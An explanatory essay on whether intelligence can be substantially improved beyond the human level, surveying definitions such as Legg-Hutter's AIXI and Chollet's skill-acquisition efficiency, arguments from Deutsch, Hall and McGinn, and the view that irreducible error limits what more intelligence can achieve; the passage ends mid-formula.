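# Can intelligence be substantially improved, and can we find out without building a more intelligent system?

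## What it would mean to improve intelligence substantially

Intelligence, in the broad sense common among researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability to achieve goals in many different situations. It is an open question whether anything could be much more intelligent than the best human minds. Some people think that human minds are already near the limit of what is possible. Others accept that better minds could exist but expect them to achieve little more, because experiments take time and parts of the world are hard to predict at any level of intelligence. A third group thinks that systems could one day surpass people by as much as people surpass other animals.

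Testing a claim about what a more intelligent system could do seems to require building one, but many people who ask whether intelligence can be substantially improved want an answer before anyone builds it.

The modern discussion goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument relies on repetition, with each system building a better one. This can happen only if intelligence above the human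 level is possible.

Later authors changed the standard of comparison. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses large organizations of humans as the standard, which is much harder to meet than the standard of any one person.

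An improvement in intelligence is substantial if the resulting system outperforms the best humans, or the best human groups, across a broad range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligent system would go further and far exceed human performance across nearly all such tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue meets neither definition because it was a narrow system, able to play chess at the highest level but do nothing else.

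### Faster, more, or better

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could improve on ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A speed improvement means thinking the same thoughts in less time. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. A collective improvement means combining more minds, or organizing them better, as a company or an academic field does. It works best on jobs that can be split into parts. Ten people looking for the same fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would. A quality improvement means thinking better thoughts with the same time and the same number of minds. The usual example is the difference between species. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) points out that humans are more intelligent than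 dogs without being faster, though nobody can say exactly what the difference is.

The borders between the three are not sharp. A faster chess program, for example, can search further ahead in the same time and so choose better moves. Bostrom thinks that each form could lead to the others, since a fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a better one. Hutter considers what happens when an agent, its surroundings, or both speed up. If both speed up by the same factor, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, and nobody inside would notice without an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to how much thinking a fixed amount of information can support. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent gets more information per decision and has less time to digest it.

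Hutter is more doubtful that adding individuals makes a group more intelligent. Ant colonies look cleverer than single ants, but it isn't obvious that the effect continues as a colony grows, and he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Even if the quality of thought has a maximum, minds at that maximum can still differ in speed and in the information they have to work with. An argument that no mind could think better thoughts than Einstein's would not rule out a million Einsteins, or one who does a century of work in a year.

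### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

To say that intelligence has a ceiling, one needs a definition of the thing that has it. Hutter and Shane Legg, who collected more than seventy existing definitions, settled in 2007 on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

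Here π is the agent, a complete rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, a process that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

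The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that makes success in simple environments count much more than success in complex ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This weighting is a numerical version of Ockham's razor, the maxim that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. Under the standard way of writing programs as bits, the weights sum to at most 1. The rewards also stay between 0 and 1, so the score does too.

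AIXI is the agent with the highest score. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can give each one a probability in proportion to its weight. Its expected reward is then the sum, over all environments, of the reward it would get in each multiplied by that environment's probability. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the Legg-Hutter formula, so an agent that always acts to maximize this expected reward has the highest score. AIXI would do this by ruling out every environment that conflicts with what it has observed, reweighting the rest, calculating the expected reward of every possible plan, and taking the first step of the best one. It need not be the best agent in every individual environment. For example, a program written for chess would beat AIXI at chess until AIXI had learned the rules.

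No computer, however large, can run AIXI, for the same reason that no program can compute K, the complexity of a string, for every string of bits. Suppose one could. A short program could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the complexity just computed. The underlying reason is Turing's result that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop and which will run forever, since AIXI would have to weigh all of them.

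So there is a maximum, and nothing physical attains it. Hutter considers the worry that a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion, starting with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. A computer can easily learn the optimal strategy there by playing against itself, and afterwards more computing power makes no difference. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but the search is too long to carry out in practice, so players can keep getting closer to the bound without reaching it. (Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player.) The real world is far richer than chess, and he leaves open whether intelligence there has a meaningful upper limit.

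He also suggests that in a society of agents that all come close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide who survives and who holds power, much as split seconds decide a race, though he admits the analogy is weak. He finds no good argument that humans should be near the top even of the possible biological scale. He responds to the suggestion that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals by writing, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

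Legg and Hutter's score cannot exceed 1 because they defined it as a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1. That bound would hold whatever minds were like. We can't work out from the formula how far the best humans are from the bound, so the definition seems to be of little further help.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

A large enough table of memorized answers could earn a high Legg-Hutter score, because the formula doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, would consider this the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets engineers give a system skill at any task. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so the skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill is not, because its programmers may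 have done the relevant thinking.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In outline, each task contributes this ratio to the total:

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the final solution has to differ from the simplest program that does well in training. It is 0 if the training situations require everything that the test situations do. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Chollet averages this over the ways training might go, multiplies by a value for each task, and averages again over a chosen range of tasks.

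A ratio like this may well have an upper bound. Take a task whose shortest adequate solution is a program 1,000 bits long, and a system that starts with 400 of those bits, so that its priors are 0.4. A perfect learner gets the other 600 bits from experience without missing or repeating any, so its experience is 0.6 and the two add up to 1. A slower learner that needs to meet each piece of information twice has an experience of 1.2 and a total of 1.6. Barring lucky guesses, no learner can get the total below 1, because all the information in the solution has to come from either priors or experience. The numerator is limited too, since generalization difficulty is at most 1 and every task has a best achievable skill.

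The bound is an inference from the structure of the definition, and it is idealized, since a system might find a different solution that also works, and random guesses occasionally succeed. Still, it makes precise the idea that a learner could be close to the best possible one, as Chollet now believes humans are. Even a learner that wastes no information can become more skilled with more experience, more memory or faster thinking. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate quantities that one could add to the definition. He also makes every measurement depend on which tasks are chosen and how much each one matters, and he does not claim that his formula is the only correct definition.

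The two definitions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. A system trained on everything people have written may outperform a clever child in almost every environment and still learn far less from each example. The system is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but the child is by Chollet's. We therefore need to know which definition someone is using before we accept their claim that intelligence has reached its limit.

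### A scale without units

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence and could rank all systems from least to most intelligent, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them, or whether the step from the fifth to the sixth is as large as the step from the sixth to the seventh. Ord thinks this problem has had much less attention than the disagreement over definitions.

His example is chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. By convention, a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo is thus a logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds directly. An imaginary program starts at a rating of 2000, gains 400 points every five years, and always plays an opponent who stays at 2000.

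| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the fixed opponent | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 15 | 3200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, while in share of points it has nearly stopped by year ten.

Arguments about "diminishing returns" have this problem too. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds 400 Elo points, returns diminish steeply in Elo, because each further 400 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last. But returns are constant in odds, because ten times the computing power gives ten times the odds. If each tenfold increase added 600 points instead, the odds would go up about 32-fold each time, and the same program would show diminishing returns in Elo and increasing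 returns in odds.

Genewein and colleagues contrast a slow future, where exponential growth in computing power yields only linear growth in capability, with a fast one, where capability grows in proportion to computing power. Without an agreed unit of capability, both could describe the same future, because the same growth can be linear in one unit and exponential in another.

A change of scale preserves order, so a player at 2800 is stronger than one at 2400 in every column of the table. Ord adds that if one measure is the logarithm of another, either both grow without limit or neither does. This does not hold for all pairs of measures. A system's average time between mistakes can grow to infinity while its accuracy only approaches 100%. In Hutter's example, a chess program's intelligence I climbs steadily towards a maximum of 1, while the rescaled quantity 1/(1−I) grows to infinity. He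 doubts that the rescaling corresponds to any real explosion, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.500.

A plateau on a graph is weak evidence of a ceiling on intelligence unless we know what the vertical axis measures. It is safer to compare who outperforms whom, and those comparisons are enough to define substantial improvement.

### Is there a single scale at all?

Some critics think that intelligence can't even be ranked. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and argues that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it has other abilities that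 are much weaker than ours. Kelly describes intelligence as a large space of different kinds of thinking, with the human kind in one corner.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, on which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are enormously many goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. Someone could build a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, and someone else could build an equally plausible model that gives a very different result. They also point out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence assumes there is a line along which intelligence can grow.

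Their objection is a strong one against any single number, including the Legg-Hutter score. The weights in that formula are less objective than they look, because they depend on K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, and K depends on the programming language. Changing the language can shift K by a constant, and a shift of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

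However, the possibility of substantial improvement does not depend on intelligence being measurable by a single number. If one system does better than another on every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Doing better on nearly every task is almost as conclusive. Suppose system A beats system B by some margin on 95 of 100 tasks and loses by the same margin on the other five. B comes out ahead only if those five tasks get more than half of the total weight. Good wrote of "all the intellectual activities" of any man and Bostrom of virtually all domains, so neither definition needs a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves allow such comparisons when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

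The remaining part of the objection is a prediction about which systems will exist. Kelly expects that machines taken together will exceed people in many respects, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He bases this on the engineering rule that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose device cannot outperform specialized ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise think that people will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from AI's.

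Even if both predictions are right, a system that outperforms the best humans in mathematics, engineering, medicine, strategy and persuasion, but remains worse at making sense of a cluttered room, would still be a substantial improvement across a broad range of tasks. The trade-off argument is also weaker for minds than for something like vehicles, because a general system can call on specialized ones, as a person does with a calculator. It doesn't need to be the best chess player if it can run a chess program.

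### Which ceiling?

People who say that AI "will hit a ceiling" may mean any of several things. Ord lists six:

- Limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game in which the other side starts with a large enough advantage, and it might find some chaotic systems, or some other agents, impossible to predict.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and programs, there is still only so much matter and energy within reach. Our solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
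- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
- Limits of training data. Existing data lack a lot of information about many fields, especially knowledge that people do not put into words.
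- Earlier limits. Progress may stall before any of these because of shortcomings in the system that started it.

Whether intelligence can be substantially improved is a question about the first two, since the other four are limits on a particular way of improving it. If neural networks on silicon chips turned out to level off just below the best human scientists, that would matter to the companies that build them and change forecasts of when better systems might arrive. But it wouldn't settle whether some other kind of system could do better, just as the top speed of propeller aircraft didn't settle how fast jets could fly.

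The first two also require different evidence. A limit on intelligence itself, near the human level, would mean that no system of any design or size could do much better than people across a broad range of tasks. A limit per unit of resource is a weaker constraint. Even if human brains made nearly the best possible use of their energy and volume, a machine the size of a warehouse could still outperform them, provided that extra resources improve performance. So a claim about a ceiling must specify the kind of system and the resources it may use.

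Ord warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an intelligence explosion would reach the limits of intelligence. Discussions of the subject often take this for granted, and then assume that the result would be perfect rationality or even omniscience. The explosion might stop well short of that, and a system could be very far from AIXI and still be a substantial improvement on any human.

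## The view that human minds are already near the top

Some people think that no mind of any design could be much more intelligent than ours, and they give two different reasons. The first, universality, is that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. The second, optimality, is that people already learn from what they see about as efficiently as any learner could. Either claim could be true without the other, because a slow and wasteful learner might still reach every truth eventually, and a nearly perfect learner might never be able to grasp some questions.

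### Universal explainers

The best-known defender of universality is David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation. He expects a real artificial intelligence to be a person in the same sense, with the same range of thought. In *David Deutsch* (2022), he went through the argument with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, dividing it into hardware and software halves.

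The hardware half borrows the idea of universality from computing. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An old phone could do everything a supercomputer does, though it might need centuries and a great deal of extra storage. Deutsch argues as follows:

1. The brain is a universal computer.
2. Other hardware can therefore beat it only in speed and memory.
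3. People can add both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. No special organ could make a difference of another kind. If a person lacked the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, or love, a device that computed the right signals and sent them to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

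The software half is about whether some concepts would stay out of our reach however much hardware we added. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that they might, just as quantum theory is out of a chimpanzee's reach. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of Deutsch's views, includes his reply from the book. He says that if Rees means speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means a limit that no tool could overcome, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than believing in the supernatural. Deutsch argues that anyone can make up a realm that only superhumans understand, and that we would have no more reason to believe in it than in the Greek gods.

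The hardware half is fairly convincing. A brain has finite memory, so it is universal only with outside storage, but people can keep adding storage. The software half needs a further argument, because running a program is different from understanding what it does. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives universal explanation from the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. One participant in the online discussion objects that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably work out A(5,5) and still not understand the result. A(5,5) is a value of the Ackermann function far too large to write down.

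Another participant answers that Deutsch does not equate the two kinds of universality. That seems right, but then the theory of computation cannot support the software half, which has to rest on Deutsch's argument against inexplicable realms. That argument gives us a reason to distrust any particular claim that something is beyond us, but it doesn't show that nothing is. Deutsch told Patel that his theory is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

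Patel asked why, if everyone is a universal explainer, more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the difference is in software, meaning people's ideas, interests and culture. In his example, someone may wish they spoke Mandarin but never want it enough to learn it, though nothing about their brain prevents them. Patel countered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which is easy to explain if hardware matters. Deutsch thought the explanation might instead be something about how adults treat the children that nobody has thought to measure.

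Deutsch's answer weakens the view that we are near the top. If software alone accounts for the difference between someone who can't read a driving licence and someone who invents quantum algorithms, then software alone can greatly change what a mind achieves. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind, if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. So we can't infer from the universality of the hardware how good the software can get. To rule out another step as large as the one from apes to people, Deutsch has to rely on his view that becoming an explainer is a single jump with nothing above it. In the book he presents this as a guess that he tentatively assumes.

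### Does learning have a universal level?

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) asks whether learning has a threshold like the one in computing. A pocket calculator does only what its designers built in, but a machine with a small set of basic operations can compute anything that any computer can. Hall suggests that the equivalent threshold in learning may be the level at which a program can improve itself without limit. People may not have reached that level. A human might build a machine as intelligent as a human, and that machine might build another, without any of them being able to build a more intelligent one.

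His case against a universal level starts with animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but some concepts are beyond them however long they try, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. People also learn in fixed phases and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. The AI programs of the time had similar limits. Eurisko, a learning program from the early 1980s, worked well at first and then stopped making progress. We should expect such limits in general because every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some kinds of pattern over others, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but only on the problems that suit it.

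On the other side, Hall points to Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses. It can find any regularity in any sequence of symbols. No computer can run it, but he sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He also thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees needs a special explanation. The two species have almost the same genes, yet people live all over the planet, and about as many human babies are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees in the world. A general and unlimited ability to learn would explain this.

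Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most compelling. One scientist may get stuck in a single way of thinking, but a community can try many different biases until one fits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them, so he argues that the universal level can't be higher than the human one. He concludes that machines may become faster than us and hold more information, but won't be qualitatively different.

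We would expect to see a few centuries of scientific progress whether there were no limit or a limit that science has yet to reach. Hall's conclusion is also about communities. He suspects that the average person is just below the universal level and that reaching it takes the ability of a research scientist, whose IQ he puts at about 140. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. If so, differences in quality within the human range are very important, and it would be odd to assume that differences just above that range are not.

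### How long "eventually" takes

Universality describes what a mind can do given enough time. Suppose two minds run the same program, but one runs it a thousand times faster. The fast mind could do all the thinking of the slow one's 40-year career in about two weeks. The two are equal in Deutsch's sense, because each can eventually work out anything the other can. But the fast one would have a large advantage in designing a treatment during an epidemic or competing for a patent.

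Hall considers the reverse case, in which a human-level AI becomes a thousand times faster. He expected ten years of progress in computer chips to achieve this at no extra cost. The AI could then take a college course in ten minutes, including the homework, and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. He admits that it is hard not to consider such a mind strictly more powerful than a human one. Deutsch likewise grants that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities.

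Deutsch would reply that people can speed themselves up with the same technology. Patel doubted that expanding a human brain would be so easy. But even if it were, a person who thinks a thousand times faster than anyone alive today would be a substantial improvement on the best humans. Deutsch would therefore be taking for granted that greater intelligence is possible, and addressing who might benefit from it.

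### A bound on intelligence per operation

If we set speed aside, we can ask how much intelligence a program gets out of each operation the computer performs. Hall argues that this must have an upper limit, in a blog post, the Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*. The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program written out as instructions. Searle used it to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Hall uses it as a very slow computer:

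1. If AI can run as an ordinary program, a man with cards and files could run the same program by hand. Hall guesses that this would be about a quadrillion (10^15) times slower.
2. Count speed as part of intelligence, as people ordinarily do, and divide by the number of operations per second. The result measures how efficiently the program produces intelligence.
3. Now let the program rewrite itself to be more efficient. The man can have more cards and files, but he still flips cards at the same rate.
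4. If efficiency could grow without limit, the program could eventually make up the whole factor of a quadrillion. The man in the room would then keep up with a normal conversation, or think faster than any human.
5. That is clearly impossible, so efficiency has an upper limit.

Step 2 assumes we can put a number on intelligence, which is doubtful, but the argument works just as well if we count the operations a program needs to finish a given task. The conclusion is also easy to defend, because a program must perform at least one operation for each symbol it reads or writes, so rewriting it can't reduce the count to zero.

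But this limit is extremely loose. The room's slowness rules out only an improvement of roughly a quadrillionfold. If a program were a million times as efficient as the original, the room would still be a billion times too slow, taking about 32 years over each second of thought. That isn't absurd, so the argument allows a millionfold gain in efficiency. It also limits only what a mind can do with each operation, and a computer that performs more operations can still do more. Hall doesn't seem to think that people are near the limit. In his 2007 paper he calls human creativity "the tiniest sliver", like the first edge of the sun at dawn.

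### Making the ball rounder

Chollet agrees that there is a bound and adds that people are close to it. He made this claim in a series of posts on X in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* Chollet considers intelligence a conversion ratio with a best possible value, in line with his formal definition of it as skill-acquisition efficiency. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence like height and imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because any further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

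He concedes that smart individual humans aren't quite at the bound, and that machines will process information faster, with unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he doesn't consider these advantages part of intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from external tools.

Smith had made a similar conjecture a year earlier, that people may specialize in a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement, and may have nearly reached the theoretical maximum at those. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person if you asked him where to get lunch. This is weak evidence of a maximum, because lunch is a matter of taste with little at stake, and we might not notice if someone were much better at choosing it.

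The important premise in Chollet's argument is that people are close to the bound, and neither his definition nor the image of the ball supports it. Suppose we measure a learner's efficiency by the share of the available information it uses. A learner at 90% can improve by only a ninth, one at 50% can double its efficiency, and one at 1% can become a hundred times as efficient. The bound is the same for all of them, so we can't infer from its existence which of them we resemble. To find out, we would have to measure how well people learn compared with the best possible learner.

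The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts that people are close to the best possible at learning from few examples, but thinks this makes them good only at certain problems. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no method of learning beats any other on average across all possible problems. He argues that human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a handful of companions or planning a few steps ahead, and may be far from the best possible at kinds of problems that evolution never tested.

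The theorem supports Towell's argument less than it seems to. Most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to find, and we never need to solve them, so it doesn't show how much room there is for improvement on the problems we do face. On that question, Towell relies on the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which takes into account how thousands of parts of a protein affect one another. People had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, without solving it.

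Towell uses the example to challenge Chollet's claim about tools. A notebook gives you more storage, but it doesn't let you think about more things at once. You could write down 500 variables, but you could still consider only about seven at a time, so you would miss a pattern that appears only when you look at all of them together.

Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool, which people built and now use. That is true, and AlphaFold is also too narrow to show that broad improvement is possible. But if we credit people with whatever their machines can do, then no machine could ever be more intelligent than people with tools, and the claim would be true by definition. It has content only if it limits how much of the thinking the tool may do.

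### Small gains over long chains

Even if Chollet is right and only slight improvements in the quality of thought remain, they can add up when each step of a long task depends on the ones before it. Suppose one reasoner gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

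| Steps in the chain | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

The two reasoners would be hard to tell apart on a test made up of single steps. Over 500 steps, however, the second succeeds about 61% of the time and the first less than 1%. The first has a 50% chance of completing a chain of 69 steps, and the second has the same chance at 693. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore lets a reasoner complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

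A defender of Chollet's view can reply that people check their work and get colleagues to check it too. Suppose that checking catches nine mistakes out of ten. The weaker reasoner's error rate then falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of getting all 500 steps right rises to 61%, the same as the better reasoner's without checking. If both check, the better reasoner's chance rises to 95%, so its advantage shrinks from about 92-fold to less than twofold.

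That is a good reply for proofs and computer programs, where someone can examine each step separately. It is less convincing for a business plan or a military strategy, where a mistake may not show until the end, or everyone checking the work may share the same wrong assumption. Checking also takes time and people.

The defender might also say that careless slips come from limited attention and memory, which Chollet doesn't count as part of intelligence. But then Chollet's claim allows for machines that outperform the best humans at nearly every long task, which would be a substantial improvement whether or not we attribute it to intelligence.

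### Truths closed to human minds

Some philosophers think that Deutsch is wrong about the range of human thought. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to a property or theory, meaning that its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that property or theory. He thinks that we are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness, although that property is natural. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people may hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond our abilities. Rats have limits of this kind too, since they can learn their way through many mazes but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers.

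Both think of the mind as a biological organ with a particular structure. The structure that lets a child learn a language from relatively little evidence should also make other kinds of thought difficult or impossible. This is close to Hall's argument from inductive bias.

Deutsch replies that anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. Mathematicians do this when they prove that no procedure can decide certain questions, but he thinks that people who call consciousness inexplicable do not. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, he says, we could write it into our equations and study its properties. We would lose some ability to predict the world, but not to understand it. Hall similarly argues that we can work around some of our built-in limits. Nobody can visualize a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians have found other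 ways to represent such objects and predict their properties, and it gets easier with practice.

A recent case in mathematics at least partly supports Deutsch and Hall. Noahpinion reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim, open for 87 years, about when certain algebraic functions have inverses, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. People had failed to find the answer but could apparently follow it once they had it, so long failure to solve a problem is not good evidence of closure. This is only one case, though, and a mathematical disproof may be unusually easy to follow because people can check it line by line.

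A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* suggests a position between Deutsch's and Rees's. A child in kindergarten could learn to carry out every operation of Boolean logic without knowing why they were doing it, then understand it years later, after their mind had grown. Similarly, a person whose brain gradually gained better hardware might come to understand anything, yet be unable to explain it to their former self. Deutsch would then be right that nothing is permanently beyond human understanding, but some things would still be beyond people as they are now, as Rees holds.

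If McGinn and Chomsky are right that some truths are beyond human understanding, and some other possible mind could understand them, then human minds are not at the top in the range of what they can understand. McGinn's comparisons with animals suggest that such a mind is possible, since people understand many things that monkeys can't. But a truth that no possible mind could understand would give no other mind an advantage over ours.

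It also matters how many such truths there are and what one could do with them. Understanding consciousness would not make a mind a substantial improvement on ours if it were no better at anything else. Making a tenth as many mistakes could well be enough, even for a mind with all our blind spots.

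## The view that the world limits what more intelligence can achieve

On one view, even if much better minds can exist, they would achieve little more than people do, because the world limits how well anyone can do at most important tasks. A perfect reasoner can't recover facts that nobody recorded, predict a storm months ahead, compare more options than any computer could list, or learn the result of a drug trial before the patients get better or worse. The view also assumes that people already do about as well as these limits allow.

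The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the question should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, and that people owe most of their power to their tools. They also think there are few real-world intellectual tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does at chess, though they don't predict that it will stop improving. At many other tasks, they argue, the available data don't determine the outcome, so even the best possible predictor would make errors, and trained people already make few errors beyond those.

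They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions are useful here because people can start testing them with existing systems.

### How much error is irreducible?

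Forecasting contests often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the difference between the probability that the forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has a chance p, given everything the forecaster could know, and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. For events with a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21, while someone who always says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. The perfect forecaster's score is less than 5% better, and it would take a great many questions to tell the two apart.

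However, p depends on the information available. Suppose somebody finds a way to sort those events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The best possible scores in the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The irreducible error has fallen from 0.21 to 0.17, although the events are the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they never meant irreducible error to be a fixed number, and that better polling or training would reduce it. They claim that forecasting is unlike chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They consider the calculations in forecasting fairly simple, so a well-trained team with ordinary software can get almost everything possible out of the data.

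The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied to the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason to assume that the limit lies exactly at the human level. They suggest that someone writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits to be the upper limit. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group who did better than previous forecasters. Later, the forecasting site Metaculus found ways to weight and combine many people's forecasts that beat single individuals. At each stage, the best performance so far could have been mistaken for the limit. Still, they grant that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left to improve.

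Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better tools also improve the human performance in the comparison, because people are special in their mastery of tools, including AI. Taken to its extreme, this argument has the same problem as Chollet's point about tools, since a team of forecasters could copy the AI's answer. The original wording is better because it allows the humans only simple automated tools.

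### Data that nobody has

In polling, it is possible to calculate how far missing data limit what anyone can conclude. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss a US poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of the people who answered supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people in the sample answered. If r is the share who answered and m is Trump's support among them, his support in the whole population lies somewhere between

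r × m and r × m + (1 − r)

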